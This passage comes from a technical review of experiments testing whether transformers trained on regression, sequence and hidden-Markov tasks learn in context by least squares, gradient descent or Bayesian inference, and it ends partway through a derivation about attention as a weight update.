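A natural way to distinguish between the candidate algorithms is to test the model on prompts unlike its training data. The usual argument is that a general algorithm works on any data, so a model that fails when the data change cannot be running one.

The argument works for least squares but not for every algorithm. In the example with inputs 1 and 2, each gradient step with $\eta/n=1/6$ multiplies the distance from the least-squares weight by $1-5/6=1/6$. If both inputs double, the multiplier becomes $1-20/6\approx-2.3$, and the estimate overshoots by more at every step. The trained layer of von Oswald and colleagues failed on larger inputs in the same way as gradient descent. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* shows a similar weakness in a trained linear layer, which still works when the task or the distribution of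 the query changes, but not when the distribution of the inputs as a whole changes.

A Bayesian whose prior matches the training tasks should fail on other occasions, and in a predictable way. Given a task that the prior excludes, the Bayesian settles on something close to the nearest task that the prior allows. For linear regression with little or no noise, the plain versions of the three candidates make these predictions:

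| Change from training | Least squares | Gradient descent with a fixed rate | Bayesian with the training prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger inputs | No added error | Diverges | No added error |
| Inputs from new directions | No added error | No added error | No added error if the prior covers weights in those directions |
| Weight vectors 10 times longer | No added error | Squared error grows 100-fold | Squared error grows 100-fold if the prior is Gaussian |
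| Weight vectors from a region absent in training | No added error | No added error | Predicts as if the vector were the nearest one in the training region |

The factor of 100 follows from linearity. If every output is 10 times larger, then the gradient steps, the prediction and its error are also 10 times larger, so the squared error is 100 times larger. The ridge formula, which gives the Bayesian answer under a Gaussian prior, is also linear in the outputs.

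### Inputs from new directions

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, with 40 examples per prompt. The weight vectors could point in any direction, but all the training inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer did well on new prompts from this subspace, but its error was far higher when the inputs came from the other ten directions. Least squares did equally well on both kinds of input. When inputs combined the two, the transformer's error rose gradually as the part outside the training subspace grew.

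Hill and colleagues tested whether the network runs least squares but ignores the part of each input that lies outside the training subspace. They projected the inputs onto that subspace before fitting least squares, and the resulting errors did not match the transformer's.

These results count against plain gradient descent as well as least squares. The unfamiliar inputs had exactly the same distribution as the training inputs apart from a rotation, so a fixed learning rate that worked for one set would have worked for the other. Bayesian inference with the training prior would also have worked on the unfamiliar inputs, because that prior covered weight vectors in all 20 dimensions.

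Less strict versions of both views are still possible, however. The Bayesian loss argument applies only to the kinds of prompt that occur in training, and none of these had inputs in the other ten directions. Under the gradient descent view, the trained step may be preconditioned. If no training input points in some direction, the training loss does not depend on the preconditioning matrix's entries for that direction, and training leaves them close to their starting values. Such a model would take gradient steps and still fail the test.

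Something similar happens when the weight vectors, instead of the inputs, leave the training subspace. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a single layer of linear attention trained on weight vectors from several subspaces. The layer's prediction has the form of a preconditioned gradient step. They prove that it can handle any new weight vector in the span of those subspaces, but not vectors outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) also proves that the layer generalizes within the span, even to regions where the training distribution had zero density. The layer fails outside the span because it learns to discard components that no training task had. A Bayesian with the same training tasks would discard them too, so this failure cannot distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian inference.

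Hill and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their transformers when they restricted the weight vectors instead of the inputs. They also calculated the weight vector implied by the transformer's predictions. Its average length was 0.35 within the training subspace and 0.04 outside it. Both accounts predict this pattern, although any good method would show it on prompts whose true weight vector lay inside the subspace.

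They also treat the transformer's accuracy on prompts from the training distribution as evidence against the least-squares hypothesis. With more than 20 examples, its error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares. But the error of ridge regression, a standard algorithm, was also several orders of magnitude higher, so the gap shows only that the transformer does not compute least squares exactly.

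In a further test, all the inputs were multiplied by factors from 0.5 to 10. Least squares and ridge regression were barely affected, but the transformer's error grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from the training scale. This is consistent with gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, but also with a network that has no general algorithm. Training on inputs of three different scales greatly reduced the growth in error.

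### A sign of unfamiliar prompts in the residual stream

For each prompt, Hill and colleagues also collected the residual stream vectors at the input tokens just before the final readout, and calculated the directions that accounted for most of the vectors' size. The top two directions were almost the same for every familiar prompt, and the researchers call this pair a spectral signature. On unfamiliar prompts, the top two directions varied.

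To test how well the signature identifies familiar prompts, the researchers measured how closely each prompt's top two directions matched a reference pair, and marked out a region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts. The region contained 94.45% of new prompts from the training subspace and 19.39% of prompts from the other ten directions. For a transformer trained on all 20 dimensions, the figures were 91.48% and 92.9%. Prompts that matched the reference pair more closely also tended to have lower errors.

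The signature's disappearance is a useful warning that a prompt is unfamiliar, but neither its presence nor its absence reveals much about the algorithm. The final readout is linear and produces a single number, so every prediction depends on one fixed direction in the last residual stream. A network could encode its answer along that direction whether it used least squares, gradient descent or a lookup table. When the signature disappears, the network's activations have left their usual range. This could happen even in a network that runs a sound algorithm, if its components only work properly with familiar inputs.

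### Precision and larger targets

An iterative algorithm should become more accurate the longer it runs. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on problems with 20 noiseless examples in 5 dimensions, using transformers with up to 64 layers. At first, extra layers reduced the error faster than extra gradient steps would have, as Fu and colleagues had found. But going from 32 to 64 layers barely helped, and the mean squared error stalled near $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent, also using 32-bit numbers, reached an error almost a million times lower. An earlier version of the work, *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, reported a plateau at $10^{-5}$, so the level is not fixed.

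They conclude that transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms, but their own diagnosis is also consistent with transformers learning the right steps and carrying them out inaccurately. An eight-layer transformer that they trained only to multiply numbers still had a mean squared error of about $10^{-6}$, and they prove that a single softmax attention head cannot square a number exactly for all inputs. Even if a network built from such parts took the right steps, its error would stop falling once it reached the limit set by its multiplications.

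Their test on larger targets is harder to explain away. They adjusted the inputs so that gradient descent with one fixed learning rate would converge on every problem, and trained a 12-layer transformer on weight vectors from a standard Gaussian. When they made the weight vectors, and therefore the targets, ten times larger, the transformer's mean squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$. With gradient descent or ridge regression, it would have risen by a factor of 100. The transformer of Garg and colleagues had the same problem to a lesser degree, since tripling the weight vectors raised its error about 47-fold instead of 9-fold.

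As a control, Liu and colleagues also trained a different architecture, built from multiplications and convolutions, to carry out single gradient steps, and then applied it repeatedly. Its generalization error on the unfamiliar targets was 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's, so a trained network that does take gradient steps can pass this test. The transformer's failure is good evidence that its predictions are not linear in the targets, which would rule out exact least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent on the squared error.

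### Tasks outside the training region

The Bayesian account is easiest to test on weight vectors that the training prior excludes, because one can calculate in advance the errors a Bayesian learner would make on them. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained 10-layer transformers on regression in 10 dimensions. The weight vectors had length 1 and came from a spherical cap, the set of all directions within some angle of a fixed pole. They trained a model for every angle from 15° to 180°, in steps of 15°, and tested each model over the whole sphere.

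Suppose the training cap extends to 120° and the true vector is 175° from the pole. With little noise, a Bayesian predictor would settle on the nearest vector in the cap, 55° from the true one. Its expected squared error would be about 0.85, hardly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. The transformers trained on caps of about 120° or more had a low error at every angle. Those trained on smaller caps did well inside the cap and worse outside it, though the ones with caps of at least 45° still generalized to some extent. Models trained on caps of at least 45° also made good predictions for weight vectors shorter than 1, which the training prior also excludes.

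A 120° cap covers about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions, so the threshold is less impressive than it sounds. But a Bayesian whose prior excludes the rest of the sphere would get that region wrong, however small it was. The results therefore count against the view that the network is a Bayesian with exactly the training prior.

That view fits the results better within the training region. When the prompt contained few examples, models with caps up to about 90° had lower error than least squares, as a predictor with a narrow prior should. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also finds that transformers trained on few tasks behave like a predictor that has memorized those tasks, and that transformers trained on more diverse tasks behave like a general one.

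A defender of the Bayesian account could say that the network has a broader prior than the training tasks suggest. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would reproduce their results. But one can find a prior to fit almost any pattern of generalization after seeing it, so the defender needs an independent reason to expect a particular prior.

These transformers generalized much better than those of Hill and colleagues, and the theorem about spans may explain why. Even a narrow cap contains vectors that span all ten dimensions, whereas the training data of Hill and colleagues had no component in ten directions.

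### Varied weights, inputs and noise

In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) varied the distributions of the weights, inputs and noise, and their transformers matched or outperformed least squares, ridge regression and a method that minimizes absolute errors. These results seem to contradict the failures above, but in the tests with unusual inputs, they trained and tested each model on the same distribution. The inputs differed from the standard Gaussian case but not from the kind used in training.

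Their results show more about how training shapes the algorithm. When the weights were all positive, drawn from an exponential distribution, the transformer had a lower error than the classical methods for up to about 30 examples. When the weight vectors were spread evenly over a sphere, it did no better than those methods. One would expect this pattern from a Bayesian with a prior learned from such tasks. Gradient descent on the squared error cannot take into account that the weights are positive.

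The noise experiments support the same conclusion, but some of them are weaker evidence than they appear. Four of the five kinds of noise had a positive mean, and the classical methods, as the paper defines them, had no intercept to account for it. A transformer could learn the mean in training and add it to every prediction, which may explain part of its advantage.

The fifth kind, Student-t noise with two degrees of freedom, is symmetric around zero but has infinite variance, so it produces extreme outliers. The transformer improved with more examples, but least squares and ridge regression did not. Gradient descent on the squared error should have failed too, because it converges to the least-squares answer, whereas a predictor that had learned the noise distribution would discount the outliers. Cao and colleagues did not calculate the Bayesian answer, so it is unknown how close the transformer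 came to it. They also describe the training loss as absolute error in one place and squared error in another. This matters because the best Bayesian prediction is the posterior median under absolute error and the posterior mean under squared error.

### Adversarial examples

An experimenter can also search for a separating prompt by altering the examples until one predictor gives a chosen wrong answer. In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 3), changing the first input from 1 to 7 makes the gradient step predict $\frac16(2\cdot7\cdot3+3\cdot2\cdot3)=10$, while least squares predicts about 1.1. If a transformer took that gradient step, it should also predict 10.

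*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks meant to make transformers trained on linear regression output an answer chosen by the attacker. Attacks calculated for a single gradient step worked on trained one-layer linear transformers. On GPT-2-style transformers, they increased the error but did not produce the chosen answer. Attacks also transferred poorly between GPT-2-style transformers and least squares, especially attacks designed against the transformers.

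The comparison with gradient descent covers only a single step, and a deep transformer is already far too accurate to be running just one. The comparison with least squares is more relevant but harder to interpret, because attacks transferred poorly even between larger transformers that differed only in the random seed used for training. Either the same training recipe produces different algorithms, or the success of an attack depends on details that can vary between two versions of the same algorithm. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which, because their method compares the networks' behavior without examining their internal steps.

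## Whether the algorithm's variables are found inside the model and used

If a transformer runs gradient descent or Bayesian inference, some of its activations should contain the algorithm's variables, such as a current weight vector or the numbers that determine a posterior. Its prediction should also depend on those variables. Researchers use probes to test whether the variables are present and interventions to test whether the prediction depends on them.

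### Probes, controls and interventions

A probe can recover a quantity that the network never uses or even computes. Suppose a network only carries the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) from layer to layer. A flexible enough probe could multiply and add these numbers itself to get the sum $\sum_i x_iy_i=8$. A linear probe can do less of the computation itself, but it can still fail to distinguish one quantity from another. If every prompt has the inputs 1 and 2, then $\sum_i x_i^2$ is always 5 and the least-squares weight is always one fifth of $\sum_i x_iy_i$, so any probe that recovers either the weight or the sum also recovers the other, up to a constant factor. The two are also nearly proportional for long lists of standard Gaussian inputs, because $X^{\top}X$ is then close to a multiple of the identity.

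Researchers can reduce these problems with controls, by training the same kind of probe on the network's input layer, on an untrained network, or on a network trained for a different task. If the probe does equally well on a control, its success is weak evidence of what the trained network learned to compute.

Experimenters can test directly whether a network uses a variable by intervening on it. Suppose a network answers the query 3 by ridge regression with $\lambda=1$, storing the sums 8 and 5 and predicting $3\cdot8/(5+1)=4.0$. Changing the stored 8 to 10 should raise the prediction to 5.0, and changing only the 5 to 7 should lower it to 3.0. Ablation, the removal of a component, is a cruder test because it can show that the network needs the component but not what the component represents. Gibson and colleagues used the stricter kind of test when they swapped task vectors between Markov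 chains.

### Which regression estimator, and where its parts appear

Akyürek and colleagues first proved the existence claim for two algorithms. The first takes a gradient step on one example. The second computes the ridge solution by adding one example at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a matrix inverse without recomputing it. In the worked example with $\lambda=1$, the inverse is 1 before any examples, 1/2 after the first and 1/6 after the second, and multiplying 1/6 by 8 gives the ridge weight. The ridge construction needs a much wider residual stream than the gradient step because it must store a matrix with $d^2$ entries.

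They then trained transformers on regression in eight dimensions. On data without noise, the most accurate transformer, which had 16 layers, made predictions close to those of least squares for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, it agreed with the least-squares solution that has the smallest norm. Nearest-neighbor methods, a single gradient step, and a single pass of gradient descent through the examples one by one matched the transformer's predictions less well. It did not match least squares perfectly, because with few examples its prediction was not quite a linear function of the query.

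Adding noise changed the best match to ridge regression with the penalty that Bayesian inference requires. The table covers prompts with too few examples to determine the weights. It gives the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of three estimators, divided by the dimension and multiplied by 100,000.

| Noise variance divided by prior variance | Least squares | Ridge, $\lambda=1/9$ | Ridge, $\lambda=4/9$ |
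|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 35 | 483 |
| 1/9 | 40 | 3.9 | 221 |
| 4/9 | 413 | 215 | 6.1 |

In every row, the Bayesian estimator has the smallest difference. This strongly supports the output claim, because the estimators disagree on these prompts.

The algorithm a network most resembled also depended on its depth. On noiseless data, a one-layer network was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues call these algorithmic phases. The Bayesian answer for noiseless data is least squares, so the shallow networks did not reach it.

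Gradient descent could also explain the middle phase, because a few steps from zero leave the weights too small, as a ridge penalty does. In the worked example, two steps with $\eta/n=0.1$ give a prediction of 3.6, and so does ridge regression with $\lambda\approx1.67$. The comparison included gradient descent only for one step or one pass, so it does not distinguish a network that takes a few steps from one that solves a ridge problem.

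A residual stream of 16 numbers was enough for ridge-like predictions in eight dimensions, and 32 numbers were enough in sixteen. The matrix in the Sherman–Morrison construction would have 64 entries in the first case and 256 in the second, so the trained networks must use less space than that construction does.

Akyürek and colleagues probed for two quantities in a four-dimensional problem, the moment vector $X^{\top}y$ and the least-squares weight vector. Each probe learned which positions in the prompt to read, averaged their activations, and passed the average to a linear layer or a small MLP. The moment vector became readable at about layer 7 and the weight vector at about layer 12, while neither was readable from the input layer. The MLP probe did better than the linear probe on both, so the network does not store them in the simple form that the constructions use.

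The control was another transformer, trained on data in which the weight vector was always the same and then probed on prompts with varying weights. The probes did much worse on it. Success on the original network was therefore not automatic, but the control is lenient, because a network trained on a single weight vector can ignore its examples, whereas the original network had to retain them. A fairer control would be a network that has to retain the examples for some purpose other than regression.

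The order of the two variables is consistent with both least squares and gradient descent from zero. Least squares needs the moment vector before it can compute the weights, and gradient descent needs it first because its first step is a multiple of $X^{\top}y$. The probes therefore support the part of the training claim that says the variables are present, but they do not favor either algorithm. Because these experiments read the activations without changing them, they do not test the causal claim that the model uses the variables.

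### Sequence prediction and hidden training sets

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, to come closer to how language models are trained. The items were vectors from a dynamical system, in which each state determines the next. In the simplest case, the next state $s_{t+1}$ is the current state $s_t$ multiplied by a hidden matrix. For instance, in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, the hidden multiplier is 2 and the next item is 16.

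They hypothesize that the network turns the sequence into a training set of neighboring pairs and fits a linear model $\Phi$ to them by lowering the loss

$$L_t(\Phi)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\rVert^2 .$$

It then predicts $\Phi s_t$. An early layer would have to combine neighboring items in one token, and the later layers would do the fitting.

For a single layer of linear self-attention, the construction is almost the same as in the group's earlier regression work. Stacking such layers works badly under a causal mask, so for deeper networks they propose a different one. Most of the layers change the current input, and a single gradient step from zero follows. The prediction is

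$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}s_{i+1}s_i^{\top}\right)\left(SS^{\top}+\lambda I\right)^{-1}s_t ,$$

where the columns of $S$ are the earlier inputs. The layers approximate the part of the formula from the inverse onward, called the preconditioned input, more closely as their number grows. In the regression example with $\lambda=1$, the preconditioned query is $3/6=0.5$, and one gradient step multiplies it by 8 to give 4.0. The final step is a gradient step, but the result is ridge regression, and the layers before it do most of the work by approximating an inverse.

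This hypothesis makes predictions about specific layers. When each state was fully visible, a linear probe on the first attention layer's output recovered the previous item almost perfectly but did poorly on older ones. When each state was only partly visible, so that good prediction required a longer history, the probe recovered about four earlier items. This is better evidence than one successful probe because what the layer stored changed with what the task required.

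Results from the later layers also fit the hypothesis. In networks with linear attention and in standard seven-layer transformers, linear probes for the preconditioned input and for the next item both improved with depth and context length. The result for the next item is weak evidence, because the correct answer should become easier to read in the later layers of any network that predicts well. The result for the preconditioned input is more specific, but Newton's method or any other way of computing the ridge solution could also produce it.

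The comparison of weights gives a mixed result. A trained single layer had the structure of the construction and matched one gradient step almost exactly, with both the starting point and the learning rate learned in training. For six layers, von Oswald and colleagues found a formula that reproduced the trained network with 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200. Interpolating between the network's weights and the formula's lost almost no accuracy. But they found the formula hard to interpret and could not connect it exactly to their construction, so it is evidence that the deep network is highly regular, not that it runs the proposed algorithm. The construction did match the deep network's accuracy, with settings they had tuned for accuracy rather than for resemblance to the network.

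They also intervened on standard transformers by replacing one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate its outputs. When the inputs had high enough dimension, replacing any layer after the first hardly affected the loss. This is evidence against those layers working like induction heads, which find the closest earlier match and copy what followed, because that needs a sharply nonlinear softmax. The first layer could not be replaced this way, which fits its proposed role of copying neighboring items into one token. The test gives causal evidence about the kind of computation a layer performs, but it does not show that changing an internal estimate of $\Phi$ would change the prediction to match.

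Their argument from a new "mesa-layer" is less convincing. They designed this layer to solve the regularized least-squares problem exactly, and a two-layer network containing one outperformed the seven-layer transformer. They count this in favor of the hypothesis, but least squares solves these tasks well, so a layer with least squares built in should help regardless of how ordinary transformers work.

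A test on new data gave stronger support. A transformer trained on dynamical systems was given a list of regression examples, and its error rose before eventually falling as examples accumulated. Pairing every item with the next can cause this rise because it creates false pairs. For instance, the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, written as 1, 2, 2, 4, also produce the pair 2 → 2. Ordinary least squares fitted to all neighboring pairs had a similar error curve. This similarity is better evidence that the transformer pairs neighboring items than that it uses any particular method to fit them.

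Together, the results establish the existence claim and support the output claim on these tasks. They support the training claim well for one linear layer but only partly for deeper networks. The causal evidence goes no further than replacing whole layers.

### Can one machine's states stand in for another's?

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, devised a test for Bayesian inference that goes beyond an ordinary probe. They used recurrent networks built around an LSTM layer, not transformers, and trained them on ten prediction tasks, such as predicting flips of a coin with unknown bias, and four bandit tasks, in which an agent learns by trial and error which of two options gives more reward. Every task had an exact Bayesian solution, and each episode lasted 20 steps.

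Both the network and the Bayesian solution are state machines, which take in an observation, update an internal state and give an output. For coin flips with a standard prior, the Bayesian machine needs only the numbers of heads and tails. A machine $M$ simulates a machine $N$ if some function $\phi$ translates every state of $N$ into a state of $M$, subject to two conditions:

1. If an observation takes $N$ from one state to another, the same observation takes $M$ between the translated states.
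2. $M$ gives the same output from a translated state as $N$ gives from the original.

The Bayesian machine and the network are computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other. The Bayesian machine is in the same state, two heads and one tail, after heads, tails, heads as it is after tails, heads, heads. A network that also remembers the order is in a different state after each sequence. A function can translate both of the network's states into the same pair of counts, but no function can translate that pair back into two different states. The Bayesian machine can therefore simulate this network, but not the other way around.

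Real networks have continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues tested an approximate version. They reduced the network's state to its main directions of variation, trained an MLP to translate between the two kinds of state, and measured the error in the translated states. They also ran the receiving machine's output function on the translated states and compared the results with the original outputs.

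The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions. When the networks' states were translated into Bayesian ones, both the states and the outputs matched well. When Bayesian states were translated into network states, the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need, such as the order of the coin flips.

Translating from the Bayesian machine to the network was less successful, but it comes closest to an intervention, because it puts an artificial state into the network and uses the network's own output layer to produce the prediction. Translating the other way amounts to using a probe and then computing the output with a known formula. If the network's predictions depended only on the Bayesian quantities, translating into the network should have worked even when the network also retained the order. One possible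 reason for the failures is that the translation produced states that the network never reaches in normal use.

In the control with untrained networks, the error in translated states was often no higher than with trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which a large random network sends each history of observations to a different state. The state preserves the history in jumbled form, and a flexible translator can recover the counts from it. A low error in the states is therefore not enough, and the test also depends on the outputs.

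For recurrent networks on these tasks, the study firmly establishes the claim about outputs. It gives good evidence that the trained states contain the Bayesian quantities, but only partial evidence that those quantities produce the outputs. On that last point, the word "implement" in the title is stronger than the results support.

### Belief states in the residual stream

A transformer has no single memory that it updates step by step, so a Bayesian state could appear in it in many ways. Hidden Markov models make the search for such a state more concrete. Suppose a hidden Markov model has two states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. An observer who initially considers A and B equally likely and then sees a 1 gives A a probability of 0.8. Since the state may change, the probability of A at the next step is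 $0.8\cdot0.9+0.2\cdot0.1=0.74$. The observer's probabilities for A and B are its belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points an observer can reach may form a fractal.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from such models. They found a linear map from the residual stream to the belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the predicted fractal. In one process, some different belief states give the same next-token probabilities. The residual stream still distinguished them, so the map recovered more than those probabilities.

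An attention layer processes all the earlier tokens in parallel, so it cannot revise a belief one token at a time. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the partial update a layer could make under this constraint. It predicts the resulting attention patterns and arrangement of activations, and reports that trained networks fit these predictions. This links the belief states to particular parts of the network, which a probe alone does not do. Both papers support the training claim in small task-trained models. To support the causal claim, an experimenter would have to change the belief state in the activations and show that the model's predictions change to match.

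### Tasks with a known posterior

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) measured outputs precisely and searched for the mechanism behind them. They used tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels, for which they could calculate the posterior exactly and which had far too many possibilities to memorize.

In the simplest task, a random one-to-one function, or bijection, maps 20 symbols to 20 symbols. The network sees some input-output pairs and predicts the output for a new input. Outputs that have already appeared are impossible, and the rest are equally likely. The entropy of the correct prediction is $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits before the network sees any pairs and falls to 1 bit when two outputs remain. The main measure of error is the average absolute difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and the correct entropy.

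A six-layer transformer had an average error of 0.003 bits in the main account of this task and 0.007 in the comparison of architectures. Matching the entropy doesn't show that the distribution is right, because a network that split its probability between two impossible outputs would also have an entropy of 1 bit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions. On average, about 2.7% of the probability was on the wrong outputs. The agreement is close, but the paper overstates it by calling the inference exact. It also wrongly describes the 0.003-bit error as smaller than single-precision rounding error, which is thousands of times smaller than 0.003 bits.

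In a second task, each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states, described in a header. A transformer trained on 20 steps had an error of 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, 0.0125 over 30 and 0.029 over 50. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the increase to accumulated numerical errors, and take its gradualness as strong evidence for a general recursive algorithm. But in most hidden Markov models of this kind, the effect of an early error on the belief state fades as new observations arrive. A network that repeated the correct update should therefore stay accurate, so the growing error suggests that the transformer's update depends partly on position.

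They also trained Mamba and an MLP, neither of which uses attention. Mamba is a recurrent model whose memory updates depend on the current input. The MLP had no recurrence and received the whole context at once. A third task tested whether networks could recall a given symbol's partner from a list of pairs.

| Network | Bijections, error in bits | Hidden Markov models, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
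|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Near-Bayesian outputs do not require attention, since the LSTM did almost as well as the transformer on bijections and Mamba did better on hidden Markov models. The transformer's error of 0.049 is also about 650 times that of the other transformer, which is almost the same size and which Agarwal and colleagues describe as optimized for the task. Two versions of the same architecture can therefore differ more than two different architectures do.

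Agarwal and colleagues attribute the results in the table to three abilities: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs about a changing state, and retrieving items by content. They argue that transformers have all three and LSTMs only the first. However, each ability corresponds to one of the tasks, so the explanation needs testing on other tasks. The GINC experiments of Xie and colleagues fit it poorly, because an LSTM outperformed transformers there on text from hidden Markov models. But GINC used five fixed concepts, while Agarwal and colleagues put a new model in the header of each sequence. Their LSTM may have failed because it couldn't use the header, rather than because it couldn't track a changing state.

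All these results concern outputs. The case for a particular mechanism rests partly on geometric measurements of the bijection network, and these are correlational.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret the keys in the first attention layer as separate axes for the hypotheses. The average absolute cosine between two keys was 0.052, where 0 means a right angle, compared with a reported 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But the standard formula for independent random vectors in $d$ dimensions, $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, gives about 0.058. Unless they drew their random vectors in some special way, the keys were hardly closer to right angles than chance would make them. For the hidden Markov network, with 256 dimensions, the formula gives 0.050, lower than the measured 0.061.

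They also found that the attention outputs lay along a smooth curve ordered by posterior entropy, and that this curve became clearer late in training as predictions improved. But in the bijection task, the entropy depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so a network that encoded its position in the sequence would produce the same curve without representing uncertainty. The hidden Markov task avoids this problem because its entropy depends on the observations. On that task, Mamba's final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, but a linear probe explained only 40% of the variation in entropy. Mamba still predicted well, so a poor linear probe result does not prove that a network lacks the information it needs.

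Attention in deeper layers was also found to concentrate on the hypotheses that remain possible. It is hard to see how this would work for bijections, where the possible outputs are those that have not yet appeared as outputs in the prompt. A simpler procedure would attend to the outputs already used, rule them out, and divide the probability equally among the rest.

The interventions were ablations. Removing any one of the six layers raised the error more than tenfold, and removing one particular head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other. This shows that the network needs these parts, but not that the head creates a set of hypotheses or that each layer carries out a step of Bayesian elimination. In a separate experiment, a network trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits over 20 steps of the hidden Markov task but 1.79 bits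 over 50, so late attention matters for longer sequences.

A stricter test would take the activations from a prompt in which one set of outputs had appeared, insert them while the network processed a different prompt, and check whether the network now ruled out the first set. Agarwal and colleagues say their claim of Bayesian inference is about the function from inputs to outputs, and the study makes a good case for that claim. The geometry offers limited support for the training claim, and the ablations give causal evidence that some components matter, but not that they hold a posterior.

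### Choosing between kinds of function

A Bayesian may also have to infer what kind of function produced the examples. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested this with functions on 16 symbols. Each function was equally likely to be a rotation, which adds a fixed number and wraps around after 15, or an arbitrary bijection. Any first pair fits some rotation. A second pair that fits the same rotation had probability 1 if the function is a rotation and 1/15 if it is an arbitrary bijection, so the probability of a rotation rises from 0.5 to $15/16\approx0.94$. A third consistent pair raises it to 0.995.

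A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this when the symbols were ordinary numbers, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. When each sequence instead had its own random labels for the numbers, with a header giving their order, the error rose to 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17 bits. The correct probabilities were the same with either kind of symbol, because the header supplies what a Bayesian needs. The networks ruled out outputs that had already been used but did not detect rotations.

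To trace the failure, Dalal and colleagues replaced the header with a wrong one or removed it. Neither change affected a trained network's performance, so the network was not using the header. A separate network learned to translate labels into numbers perfectly, but one trained to translate and then add reached only 18.6% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When the labels were arbitrary but stayed the same for every sequence, the original task became easy, with an error of 0.009 bits. The loss argument gives the same target for changing and fixed labels, and the difference lies in what the network manages to learn during training.

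Some kinds of function, such as involutions, do not depend on the labels. An involution is its own inverse, so if 3 maps to 7, then 7 maps to 3. Transformers that had to distinguish involutions from arbitrary bijections reached an error of about 0.01 bits even when the labels changed with every sequence. Dalal and colleagues describe this as a real capacity to detect structure, in which attention matches the current input with an earlier output.

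That description is close to an induction head working in reverse, with a learned level of confidence. Such a mechanism could produce Bayesian probabilities without storing a probability for each class of function. Dalal and colleagues report that the network's class posterior was correct to within about 0.004, but they calculated that posterior from the output probabilities. For example, if 13 outputs remain and the network gives the rotation's answer a probability of 0.54, the implied probability of a rotation is $(0.54-1/13)/(1-1/13)\approx0.50$. The figure is precise evidence for the output claim. To support the causal claim, researchers would need to find a corresponding quantity in the activations and show that changing it moves the predictions by the amount that Bayes' rule requires.

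## Whether language models trained on text learn by gradient descent

A language model could learn from its prompt by gradient descent in two ways. It could hold a small model, such as a linear regression, in its activations and fit that model to the examples in the prompt. Or the examples could change the language model's own behavior as further training (fine-tuning) on them would. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, call the idea that a prompt in effect fine-tunes the whole model the strong correspondence. They warn that researchers use "gradient descent" for both ideas, although the gradients are very different. The gradient for a linear regression is one short sum, while the gradient for a language model has to be computed back through every layer.

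The evidence for a small hidden model comes from transformers trained on regression. Johannes von Oswald wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that he claimed the result of his 2023 paper with colleagues only for the simple problems in it. He was still looking for a way to test it in pretrained models. Most experiments on real language models have tested the strong correspondence instead of the hidden model.

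### Attention written as a weight update

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. On their account, a GPT model computes "meta-gradients" from the examples in its prompt during the forward pass, and attention applies them to the model.

Their argument starts from an identity that dates from the 1960s and that Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, applied to modern networks. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each training input $x_i$ adds a matrix $e_ix_i^{\top}$ to the weights. Here $e_i$ is the error signal, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. For a new input $x$, the trained layer gives

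$$\Big(W_0+\sum_i e_ix_i^{\top}\Big)x=W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i^{\top}x).$$

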